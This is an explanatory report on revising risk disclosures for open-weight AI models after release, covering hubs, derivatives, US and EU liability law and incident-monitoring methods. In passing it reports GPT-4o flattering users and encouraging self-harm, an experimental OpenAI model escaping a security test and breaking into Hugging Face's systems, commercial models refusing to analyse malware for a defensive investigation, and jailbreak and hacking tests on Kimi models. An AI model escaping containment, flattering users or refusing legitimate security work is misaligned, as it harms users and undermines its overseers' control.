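# Updating risk disclosures for open-weight AI models after release, and whether the warnings work

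## Open-weight models and the documents that describe their risks

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer publishes the code and the training data. Examples include Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Developers usually publish such a model with a model card, a document that describes the model's uses, tests, limits and risks.

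Researchers keep testing a model after its release, and sometimes they find a hazard that nobody knew of when the developer wrote the model card. The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair or recall the copies that people already have, but it can change its risk disclosures, meaning anything it has stated about the model's hazards or limits in a model card, technical report, notice or data field. A revision is a change to those statements after release, without changing the weights. This raises the questions of whether developers should revise their risk disclosures and whether revisions change the behavior of deployers, the people and companies that run a model in a product, service or internal system.

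### What a download contains

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. A very large set of numbers, called weights, determines which output it produces. The developer sets the weights by training the model on a great many examples. Someone who downloads an open-weight model from a public site receives the files that hold the weights, some small files that software needs to load them, and usually the card. GLM-5.3 has 753.3 billion weights, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each.

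The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send and receive text through a website or programming interface. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can patch the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

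Many people want open weights because of the same features that rule out a recall. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, points out that users can adapt a model to a language the developer neglected, and that a hospital or a bank can run it without sending confidential data to anyone. But the developer cannot see or moderate what people do with the model. It also cannot rely on filters outside the model that screen its inputs and outputs, since anyone who runs the weights can switch them off.

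Open-weight releases vary in how hard they are to reverse. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model becomes much harder to get if its developer and the download sites withdraw it. NTIA adds that large, heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal tools such as takedown requests more useful against them than against a small model on somebody's laptop. At 750 gigabytes, GLM-5.3 is one of the large ones. But withdrawing a model mostly stops new copies, and people who already have it can keep using it and pass it on.

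### One release, from developer to private copy

Z.ai, the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), the company planned to release the weights two weeks later, after further safety evaluation. Until then, only Z.ai held the weights, and it could still have changed them for every user.

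Z.ai then uploaded them to Hugging Face, the best-known hub, or public site where people download model files and cards. ModelScope is another hub. In the card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that during training "cyber capability developed faster than we expected", and it listed this among the model's improvements. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3*, in a version last changed on 4 September 2026, shows 442,064 downloads and no access gate, the feature that lets a developer ask people for contact details before they download a model. Z.ai therefore had no contact list for the people who downloaded it. The download count is also a poor guide to how many people have the model, since automated systems often download the same files repeatedly.

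Some of those who took the weights are inference hosts, companies that run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access. One host, Featherless, has a page for the model, *zai-org/GLM-5.3* (2026), with prices, technical settings and its own summary. The summary presents the "emergent cyber capabilities" as a selling point and omits Z.ai's remark about being surprised. Featherless' customers never hold the weights, and this page may be the only description of the model they read. Hugging Face also passes requests from its own site to partner hosts, but customers with a key from a host can have their calls go to it directly, as Hugging Face explained when it added the host Baseten. Like the developer of a hosted model, a host can add a filter or swap the model for all its customers at once. Recall is therefore possible for these customers, but the host decides whether to do it.

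Modifiers take a model's weights, change them and publish the result, which is called a derivative. They may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, or add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the user loads alongside the originals. They may also quantise the model, storing its numbers at lower precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware, or merge it with one or more other models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the links between models and their derivatives across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 derivatives. Only eighteen were made directly from IBM's original, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantisation. All the others descended from just two of those eighteen, down to a fifth generation, so most of the people working on a Granite derivative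 had started from someone else's version of IBM's model.

Granite has few derivatives compared with Alibaba's Qwen models, for which Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 in its spring survey of the hub. Hugging Face also observed that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute models now influence much of what ordinary users can run. Whoever modifies a model decides what to write in the new model card. Deployers see that card first, and see the original developer's card only if they follow a link back, which the modifier may not have supplied.

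Deployers may hold a model's weights or rent access from a host. Hugging Face itself became a deployer in the summer of 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into its systems. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the company first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and then used a Chinese open-weight model for the investigation. The people who use a deployer's product don't have the weights, and most don't know that a card exists.

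Finally, some copies are private, kept on a company's internal storage or a hobbyist's disk. People can share these without a hub. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. NTIA cites BitTorrent as a channel designed to be outside any single party's control. People who receive weights this way may have no model card.

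### A card that changes and a copy that does not

More became known about GLM-5.3's risks after its weights were released. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of its hacking abilities on 17 September. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported tests by Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. The testing firm Irregular's results came out a month later and were covered in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Z.ai could add such findings to its model card in minutes. On Hugging Face, the card is a text file, README.md, in the same folder as the weights, and Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a button for editing it.

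The effect of updating a model card depends on how each person obtained the model. Every time a developer changes a file, the hub records a new version of the whole folder and gives it a unique forty-character code, the commit hash. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* explains how the standard download software stores these versions on a user's machine. In its example, a user has saved two versions of a small model. Each has its own model card, README.md, one of 398 bytes and the other of 1.4 kilobytes, but both point to the same 321-megabyte weights file. The developer changed the card but not the weights, and the older card is still on the user's disk as it was when downloaded.

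The software fetches the latest version by default, so a deployer who downloads the whole folder again will receive the new card, but many deployers have no reason to download it again. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* shows how to request a specific version by its commit hash. This practice, known as pinning, protects a product from untested changes. It also keeps the old card in place, so the deployers who are most careful about their software can easily miss a revision. The same guide explains how to download only certain kinds of file, and a deployer who downloads only the weights gets no card at all.

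| Person or company | Effect of an edit to the developer's card on the hub |
|---|---|
| Visitor to the model's hub page | Sees the new text straight away |
| Deployer who downloads the latest version of the whole folder again | Receives the new card with the same weights |
| Deployer who has pinned an older version | None, unless someone there visits the page |
| Deployer who downloaded only the weights | None, and has no older card to compare |
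| Customer of an inference host | None, unless the host rewrites its own page |
| User of a derivative | None, unless the modifier passes the change on |
| Holder of a copy from outside the hub | None |

Developers on Hugging Face can use the new_version field to announce that a model has been replaced. The field displays a link to the newer model, but only on the older model's page.

### Model cards, system cards, licences and use policies

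Model cards predate the current generation of language models. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. They suggested nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Their sample cards covered a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. They were mainly concerned that a model might work well on average but badly for some groups of people. They drew on food and toy warning labels for the part about unsuitable uses.

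One of the cases that motivated Mitchell and colleagues was a failure found after release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems already on sale did not detect her face. She and colleagues later measured how much more often such systems failed on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted each card to state the model's version, partly so that readers could match known bugs to the right version. This also helps when a card is revised, because a new warning about an old model has to specify which copies it applies to.

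On today's hubs, a model card combines text for people with data fields for software, including the licence and the name of the parent model. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* recommends a card but does not require one, and Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of the models they studied. How much a reader can learn about risk from those cards varies widely.

People sometimes confuse model cards with system cards, licences and acceptable-use policies. A system card covers a whole product as its developer runs it, including the filters, the monitoring and tests of the combined system. Developers of hosted models commonly publish one, but much of what it describes stays on their servers, so it would be a poor guide for someone who has only the weights. A licence gives legal permission to use a model. Some open-weight licences restrict how people may use or redistribute the model,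 though NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce. An acceptable-use policy lists the uses that a developer forbids. The developer of a hosted model can watch for violations and close accounts, but users of open-weight models usually have no account to close. Licences and policies set out what deployers may do, while a model card should explain what is likely to go wrong if they do it. New findings can make a model card out of date even when the permissions stay the same.

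Prescription drug labels serve a similar purpose to model cards and have a much longer history. Regulators use "label" to mean a detailed text for doctors and pharmacists, not just the sticker on the bottle. In it the manufacturer states what the drug treats, at what dose, who should not take it and what harms it can cause. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the text before the drug goes on sale. The trials behind that first version are usually too small to reveal rare harms, so the manufacturer revises the label as reports come in from ordinary use, sometimes because the regulator orders it to. People likewise learn part of what belongs in a model card only after release. However, no regulator approves the wording of a card on a hub. A more basic difference is that patients who finish their pills have to return to the pharmacy, where the next supply comes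 under the current label, while a deployer who has a model's weights can keep using them and may never need to visit the hub again.

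## The case for and against revising disclosures after release

A developer that learns of a new hazard can edit its model card in minutes, but many people will never see the edit. Whether the developer should revise the card, and how much effort it should put into telling people, depends on what deployers can do with the information and how difficult they are to reach.

### Reasons to revise

The developer usually knows its model best. It has the training data, its own test results and the engineers who built the model, so it can judge whether an outsider's finding is real and how far it extends. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on dri.es by the founder of Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, assigns responsibility according to what each party controls. In this view, product builders answer for the data and tools they connect to a model, users answer for deliberate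 misuse, and the developer answers for training, testing, release and documentation. The developer still controls its documentation after release.

Outside testers sometimes learn more than the developer about a particular hazard, as several did with GLM-5.3's hacking abilities. Even then, the developer's model card is still what people consult when they choose a model.

A model card can mislead deployers if nobody updates it. Someone who downloads a model a year after its release will probably assume the card describes what the developer knows now. A reassuring line about safety tests does the most harm, because a deployer may rely on it and skip its own tests. In *What you ship might sue you*, Pusey (2025) warned open-source maintainers that they could face negligence claims if they know of a critical flaw and keep promoting the code for sensitive uses. Labels such as "AI-safe" might also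 create express warranties, which are promises about a product that a court can enforce.

Deployers also have ways to act on a warning. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, reports on a 2024 workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with GitHub. Its list of measures for companies that build on open models includes output filters, misuse monitoring and incident response plans. The dri.es essay gives the example of a coding agent whose model can produce a command that would alter a database, but the command runs only if the agent has permission to run it. A deployer who learns that a model sometimes produces destructive commands can withdraw the permission, require a person's approval or switch models.

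A warning won't stop someone who wants the dangerous capability. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish deliberate misuse from reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed actions. Warnings mainly help with reckless use, so the case for revising them is stronger when a model gives bad dosing advice than when it is good at writing malware. A warning about malware may still lead an inference host to add a filter.

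### Objections to a duty to revise

The most obvious objection is that a notice does not change the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that users can also bypass the safeguards built into a released model. A sceptic could go further and call the notice a way for developers to shift blame onto deployers.

A revised disclosure can change how deployers use a model even though the model stays the same, just as a new drug label changes how doctors use a drug. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the prospect of some users removing built-in safeguards is a poor reason to leave them out for everyone. The same reasoning applies to warnings that some people will ignore. The drug comparison makes the case for revising disclosures look stronger than it is, however, because a doctor makes a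 new decision with each prescription and a deployer may not.

A notice may also help attackers find a model's weaknesses. This objection is stronger for open weights than for ordinary software. When someone privately reports a flaw in Drupal, its security team keeps quiet until a fix is ready, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. Open-weight developers can release a corrected model, but every old copy keeps the weakness. Delaying the notice still helps, since hosts and large deployers can use the time to install filters.

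The findings that would prompt an update are often already public. Other organisations published the autumn 2026 findings about GLM-5.3, for example, so Z.ai would have revealed nothing by linking to them. When a finding is private, the developer can usually name the hazard and the precaution without describing the attack method. The developer has the strongest reason to wait when a hint would be enough for someone to rediscover the attack and deployers can do nothing to protect themselves.

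Over-warning does harm even when no attacker is involved. Deployers who receive a stream of trivial notices stop reading them, and others abandon a useful model because of a weak finding. A well-known example from medicine is varenicline, a stop-smoking drug whose most prominent warning the FDA later removed. In AI, a developer that tests thoroughly and reports what it finds can also look more dangerous than a rival that does neither, so a deployer may respond to an honest card by switching to a worse model. These harms justify setting a threshold for sending notices, but not leaving a serious finding out of the card.

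Small developers object that deployers may use a model for years after the student or start-up that released it has moved on. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that guidance for deployers needs continuous updating. US manufacturers have long feared the same burden. Henderson and Twerski, who helped draft the American rules on post-sale warnings, called such warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty", according to Law Journal Newsletters (2003).

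Much of the burden of updating disclosures comes from searching for new hazards. Passing on a credible report that arrives by email takes an afternoon, and a developer that has stopped checking can say in the model card when it stopped. A reasonable rule could therefore require all developers to pass on what they learn, but only large developers to keep searching.

Finally, a duty to revise disclosures might discourage open release. The Drupal founder worries that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect them from competition. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access to open models without a supervised alternative pushes people towards channels that are harder to audit. Such restrictions are much heavier than a duty to edit a model card, but a company's lawyers might treat an open-ended duty as a reason to keep the weights private.

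Some legal scholars reject any general exemption for openness. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares such an exemption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from liability for harm they caused. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open and proprietary systems to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. Their position is persuasive for a duty limited to known, serious hazards, because meeting it would cost very little compared with training a large model. A duty to monitor indefinitely is harder to justify, because it could well deter a university group from releasing a model.

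### The post-sale duty to warn in US law

American courts have dealt with a similar problem for machines, vehicles and drugs. New Jersey's supreme court said in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a drug case, that a manufacturer that learns of a danger after the sale may have to "take reasonable steps to notify purchasers and consumers" (quoted in *After The Sale*, the law firm Riker's guide to New Jersey law). The state later wrote a post-sale duty into its product liability statute.

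Many other courts look to the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A restatement summarises and organises the law that judges make, and it binds nobody until a court adopts it. Under section 10, a commercial seller or distributor is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. The duty can arise even if the product was not defective when sold. A reasonable person would warn when all four of these conditions hold:

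1. The product could cause serious enough harm to people or property to count as a substantial risk, and the seller knows this or "reasonably should know" it.
2. The seller can identify the people it might warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and those people can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

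The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied these conditions to a golf car in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012). Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car made by Textron. The only warning about riding there was on the dashboard, out of sight of anyone on the back. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of a person killed in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for details but apparently told nobody else in the company. The court predicted that New Hampshire would recognise a post-sale duty, citing decisions from the highest courts of Iowa, Massachusetts, New York and Utah, among others, and let the claim go forward.

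The first condition is often the easiest to meet for a developer of open weights. Once a government body has published a test of a model, the developer knows about the result or should. Leaving reports unread is also risky, because the condition covers what a developer "reasonably should know".

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because a developer that released its model without an access gate has no list of the people who downloaded it. In *Jenks*, by contrast, there was evidence that Textron knew which dealer owned the car, because the dealer used to ask it for replacement decals. The New Hampshire court also cited *Tate v. Robbins & Myers*, a 1986 case about a machine whose buyer could not show that he had told the manufacturer of his purchase. The trial judge refused to admit a later manual as evidence of a failure to warn, and the appeal court agreed. Anonymous downloaders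 are in much the same position as that buyer.

Developers can still identify some deployers. Inference hosts advertise the models they serve, modifiers who link to the parent model appear on the hub, and some companies buy support from the developer. A court could find that the developer had a duty to warn these deployers but not the others. This gives developers a reason not to collect contact details, even though having them makes warnings more effective, because it also makes it easier for a plaintiff to satisfy the second condition.

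The same condition requires the seller to assume that people are unaware of the risk. A developer could argue that people already knew of the hazard because newspapers had reported it. Textron argued that Jenks and the speedway already knew the danger, but the court considered what a reasonable seller would assume rather than what the victim knew. It also noted that Textron had begun putting warnings on the back of its cars in 2008, which suggested that a reasonable seller could have thought them necessary. Lawyers may therefore worry that a revised model card will help a future plaintiff.

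On the third condition, a developer can email a host, and the host can add a filter that same week, but an edit to the model card may never reach someone running a private copy. Whether the fourth condition is met depends on the method of warning. A very small risk is enough to justify editing the card, but the risk must be larger to justify spending months tracing private copies.

These are inferences from cases about physical goods, and they face two further obstacles. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists open-source release among the limits on products liability for AI. Courts may also hesitate to impose the duty on a company that supplied only one part of a product. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), Minnesota's highest court held that the maker of a motor inside a ventilator had no post-sale duty to warn the ventilator's users of a possible fire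 hazard. A developer whose model is part of someone else's product could make a similar argument.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which bases liability on a product's defect, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Member states must pass national laws by the same date. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, with five days left, Austria's government had yet to put a bill before parliament. Products on the market before that date stay under the old rules, which on a natural reading includes GLM-5.3.

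An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that it will be hard to decide what counts as a defect in a complex AI system. Under the Directive, courts must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exclusions for professional property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a company that loses money in a cyberattack has to rely on other law.

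The Directive treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it online. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, list AI systems as an example of software but exclude information and "the mere source code of software" from what counts as a product. The Directive doesn't mention model weights, so a developer might argue that a file of numbers is closer to information. That argument looks weak when standard software can run the file immediately, but courts will have to settle it.

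The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to an open repository doesn't in itself put it on the market. A hobbyist's model would normally be exempt, and a company that built it into a commercial product would be liable for its defects instead. The Directive does cover free products supplied in the course of business, so a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service is probably covered. Some open-weight models may also not qualify for the exemption because their developers withhold code or restrict use, whereas the recitals describe software whose source code is open and which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute.

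A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, or a lack of updates needed for safety, within its control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through someone else, so the developer of a hosted model clearly has it. The developer of an open-weight model can upload corrected weights but can't install them on anyone's machine. A court might decide that the ability to upload is enough, or that control over each copy ended when somebody downloaded it. The recitals, however, impose no obligation to provide updates, and they relieve a manufacturer of liability for missing security updates if the owner failed to install an update the manufacturer supplied.

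A newly discovered hazard has usually been in the weights since release, so a developer can't claim that it arose later. To avoid liability, it would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. That means the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer gains nothing by declining to test its own model. The period over which this knowledge is judged can include the time when the product remained within the manufacturer's control. If courts hold that control continues after download, a discovery in the second year after release could defeat the defence against claims from people injured in the third.

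Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Gomes therefore lists the Directive as a source of liability for deployers of modified models. But a modification counts as within the original manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. Most open licences expressly permit modification, so an injured person might argue that the original developer never gave up control.

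The Directive has no equivalent of section 10, and the reporting duties and deadlines that regulators impose come from other laws. Courts do consider a product's labelling and instructions when they decide whether it was defective, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A third party's fault doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, so if a deployer ignores a notice and its customer is hurt, the developer of a defective model remains liable to that customer. This largely answers the worry that notices shift blame to deployers, and the developer still benefits from a notice because it reduces injuries.

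Developers also have less reason than in the US to fear that a revision will count against them. Under the recitals, courts should take safety interventions such as recalls into account without presuming from them that the product was defective, and they would probably treat a revised model card the same way. Claims also generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

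The EU may add further rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, after finding no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed more regulation.

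### When a notice is worth its cost

A developer can satisfy the law and still wonder whether a notice will do any good. A simple test compares the harm it prevents with what it costs. The notice is worth sending if:

*deployments reached × share that read it × share that act × harm avoided per deployment > total cost*

Suppose that 10,000 deployments run a model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

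| Step | Invented share | Deployments remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | | 10,000 |
| Receive the notice | 30% | 3,000 |
| Read it | 50% | 1,500 |
| Change something because of it | 40% | 600 |

Only 6% of deployments change anything. Whether that is enough depends on how likely and how costly the harm is. Suppose each deployment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing $500,000, and the recommended filter halves that chance. The filter then avoids $250 of expected harm per deployment, or $150,000 across the 600 deployments that add it.

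Suppose the developer spends $20,000 investigating the finding and sending the notice. Each of the 1,500 readers spends $20 worth of time on it, which adds $30,000, and each of the 600 filters costs $100 to install, which adds $60,000. The total cost is $110,000, which leaves a net benefit of $40,000. If the notice also helped attackers cause $50,000 of expected harm, its total harm and cost would outweigh its benefit.

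The developer pays $20,000 for the notice however few people it reaches. Each deployment reached is worth $20 after the costs of reading and filtering, so the notice breaks even at 1,000 deployments, or 10%. At 3% it would lose $14,000, whereas a plain edit to the card that cost the developer $500 would gain $5,500. By this test, editing the card is therefore worthwhile in most cases where the finding is sound and doesn't help attackers, but a larger campaign is worthwhile only when the developer can reach enough people.

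The share of deployers who act because of the notice is the hardest input to estimate. It excludes those who would have read the news anyway, and the careful deployers who are most likely to read a notice may already have filters. The average can also hide large differences between deployments. One inference host that adds a filter may protect thousands of customers, so an email to twenty hosts could prevent more harm than a notice to thousands of hobbyists.

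## Finding new risks in a model that its developer cannot monitor

A developer can only warn people about hazards that somebody has found, and it cannot see how people use the copies they have downloaded. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in July 2026 that an open-weight release permanently removes measures that developers of closed models use to detect and disrupt misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes methods for monitoring open weights after release as underdeveloped.

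Like developers of open-weight models, drug companies don't observe how people use their products. They and their regulators rely on pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of safety information about medicines already on sale.

### How a side effect comes to light

Suppose a patient develops jaundice two weeks after starting a new drug. The patient's doctor sends the regulator or the manufacturer a report naming the drug, the harm and anything else the patient was taking. Trained staff then code the report by replacing the doctor's words with terms from a standard medical dictionary, so that "yellow skin" and "jaundice" end up under the same heading. The coded report goes into a database. The FDA keeps one for the US, and the World Health Organization pools reports from national regulators worldwide.

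Software screens the database for drugs reported with a particular harm more often than expected. Experts then read the reports behind each flag. They check whether the harm began after the first dose, whether it faded when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether an illness or another drug could explain it. If the link still looks plausible, they treat it as a signal, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link and deserves investigation. Many signals are not confirmed when investigated.

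Reporting is harder for AI than for drugs. A patient can read a drug's name on the box, but someone using a chatbot on a shop's website usually doesn't know which model runs it. The shop may not know the exact version either, if it rents the model from a host that serves a compressed one. A useful report would have to include the model's version, any modifications, and the instructions and tools the deployer added.

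Expert review can be much easier for open-weight models than for drugs. Doctors can rarely give a patient the suspect drug again to see whether a side effect such as jaundice returns. But a reviewer with the same weights and settings can run the same request a hundred times, count the failures, and then run it on a different model for comparison.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Popular drugs attract more reports of every kind, so the number of reports alone is weak evidence of a risk. Screeners therefore compare shares of reports. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of a product's reports that concern a given harm, divided by the same share for all other products. The calculation uses four counts, shown in the table with invented numbers for an AI model.

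| | Reports of unsafe code | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in question | a = 20 | b = 80 | 100 |
| All other models | c = 100 | d = 1,900 | 2,000 |

*Proportional reporting ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]*

Unsafe code accounts for 20 of the 100 reports on this model (20%) and 100 of the 2,000 reports on all other models (5%). The ratio of these two shares is 4.

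A common screening rule flags a product and a harm when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the harm with that product, and a statistic called chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the product and the harm were unrelated. A value of 4 or more comes up by chance about one time in twenty. In this example it is about 40, so the example passes easily. If unsafe code had made up the same share of reports for this model as it did for other models, there would have been five reports of it instead of twenty.

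Chance still produces many false alarms because screeners look at so many combinations of model and harm. A database covering 1,000 models and 20 kinds of harm would contain 20,000 combinations. Even if no model had an unusual problem, the chi-squared test alone would flag more than 400 combinations for having too many reports. The other two conditions remove some of these, and expert reviewers have to check the rest.

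Derivatives cause the opposite problem. If the twenty reports were split evenly among users of ten derivatives, and the database listed each derivative as a separate model, each would have only two reports, below the minimum of three. To count them together, the database would need a field for the parent model, and someone would have to fill it in correctly.

### Missing reports and missing denominators

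Most people who run into a problem never report it, and legal duties don't reliably fix this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. Underreporting doesn't change the ratio if it is equally common for every model and every harm. If only one incident in ten reaches the database, for example, every count shrinks by the same factor and the ratio stays at 4.

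People report some harms much more readily than others, and publicity is one of the main reasons. If a newspaper runs a story about unsafe code from the model in the example, and 20 more people report old incidents, unsafe code now makes up 40 of 120 reports. The ratio rises from 4 to 6.7 although the model is no more dangerous. Publicity can also hide a signal. If the newspaper had instead written about the model's help with malware, and 300 people had reported that, unsafe code would have made up only 20 of 400 reports. The ratio would have been 1, which would not have led anyone to investigate.

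The ratio also depends on the comparison group. People may use this model for programming and the others for conversation. If unsafe code made up 15% of reports on other coding models, the ratio against those models would be only 1.3.

The ratio also doesn't measure how often a harm happens. Twenty reports could come from 20,000 coding sessions or from 200 million, and a developer would respond very differently to each. Drug regulators can use sales and prescriptions to estimate how many people take a medicine, but for open-weight models the nearest public figure is the number of downloads. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used downloads to gauge the popularity of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. A month after release, the model had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point,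 and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

That is a reasonable way to compare early interest, but it doesn't measure use. An inference host may download a model once and then answer millions of requests with it. A deployer with a pinned copy may run it every day for a year without adding to the count. Downloads of a derivative are counted on a different page.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest getting figures from the companies that distribute models. Hubs could publish download counts and inference hosts could publish the number of queries or users, so the developer would not have to track anything. The hosts' figures would be the more useful denominator, though they would still leave out private copies.

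### Reporting systems for AI

A reporting ratio needs a pooled database, and AI has nothing comparable to the FDA's. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST, the US standards agency. They describe several incident databases, each with its own inclusion criteria, and no central body to receive reports. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. Some didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

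One of these databases, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, uses software to find incidents in news reports. A reporting ratio based on news reports would partly measure what journalists find interesting. They will write about a chatbot that says something outrageous, but probably not about a model that writes slightly insecure code for thousands of companies.

Bommasani and colleagues propose that governments run an adverse-event reporting system for AI, like those for medicines and aircraft. The designers would have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may send one, and who sees the results. They favour starting with a short list of tightly defined harms, because schemes in other fields have collected so many trivial reports that important ones were overlooked. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Confidentiality might encourage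 people to report, as it does in American aviation, where NASA collects safety reports for the aviation regulator.

Such a system would suit hosted models better than open-weight ones, because a developer can't report an incident it never hears about, even if the law requires it to. For open weights, a duty on inference hosts and large deployers would probably produce more reports, because they see the requests and the complaints. But it would face obstacles that Rao and colleagues describe. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and hosts may have promised business customers to keep their data private.

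Incident reporting can also be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US scheme for mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the government billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far larger. A voluntary form on a hub would cost far less, but it would probably attract the same people who already post complaints there.

### Other ways to find risks in open weights

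Until something like this exists, developers have to piece together evidence from other sources. The best evidence comes from outsiders who test models after release, and open weights make that testing easier. Bommasani and colleagues note that the terms of service for hosted models often forbid safety research, so testers risk losing access. Testers who have downloaded the weights don't face that risk, and other researchers can check their results on the same model.

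These tests often appear within weeks. According to NIST, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its assessment on 17 July. Occasionally, testers publish their results before the weights are released. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. That was four days before the planned date for releasing the weights, when Moonshot could still change the model for every user.

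But government testers cover very few models. The US AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, but nobody has a similar mandate to evaluate a popular derivative made by an anonymous hobbyist. A model may therefore have no published findings against it only because nobody has tested it.

Individuals and small groups can file flaw reports, which describe a weakness whether or not it has hurt anyone. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry on Kimi K2-Instruct-0905, an earlier Moonshot model. Someone tested the model with a standard set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The entry lists Moonshot as the developer and Together AI as the host that ran the model, which is useful because a failure may come from the host's settings rather than the weights. But the result rests on only three attempts for each of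 two automatic checks, so it gives a developer little more than a reason to run a proper test.

Flaws in other companies' models are also worth following. Bommasani and colleagues point out that jailbreaks that work on one language model often work on others, and they want a system for passing such findings to every developer and deployer who may need them.

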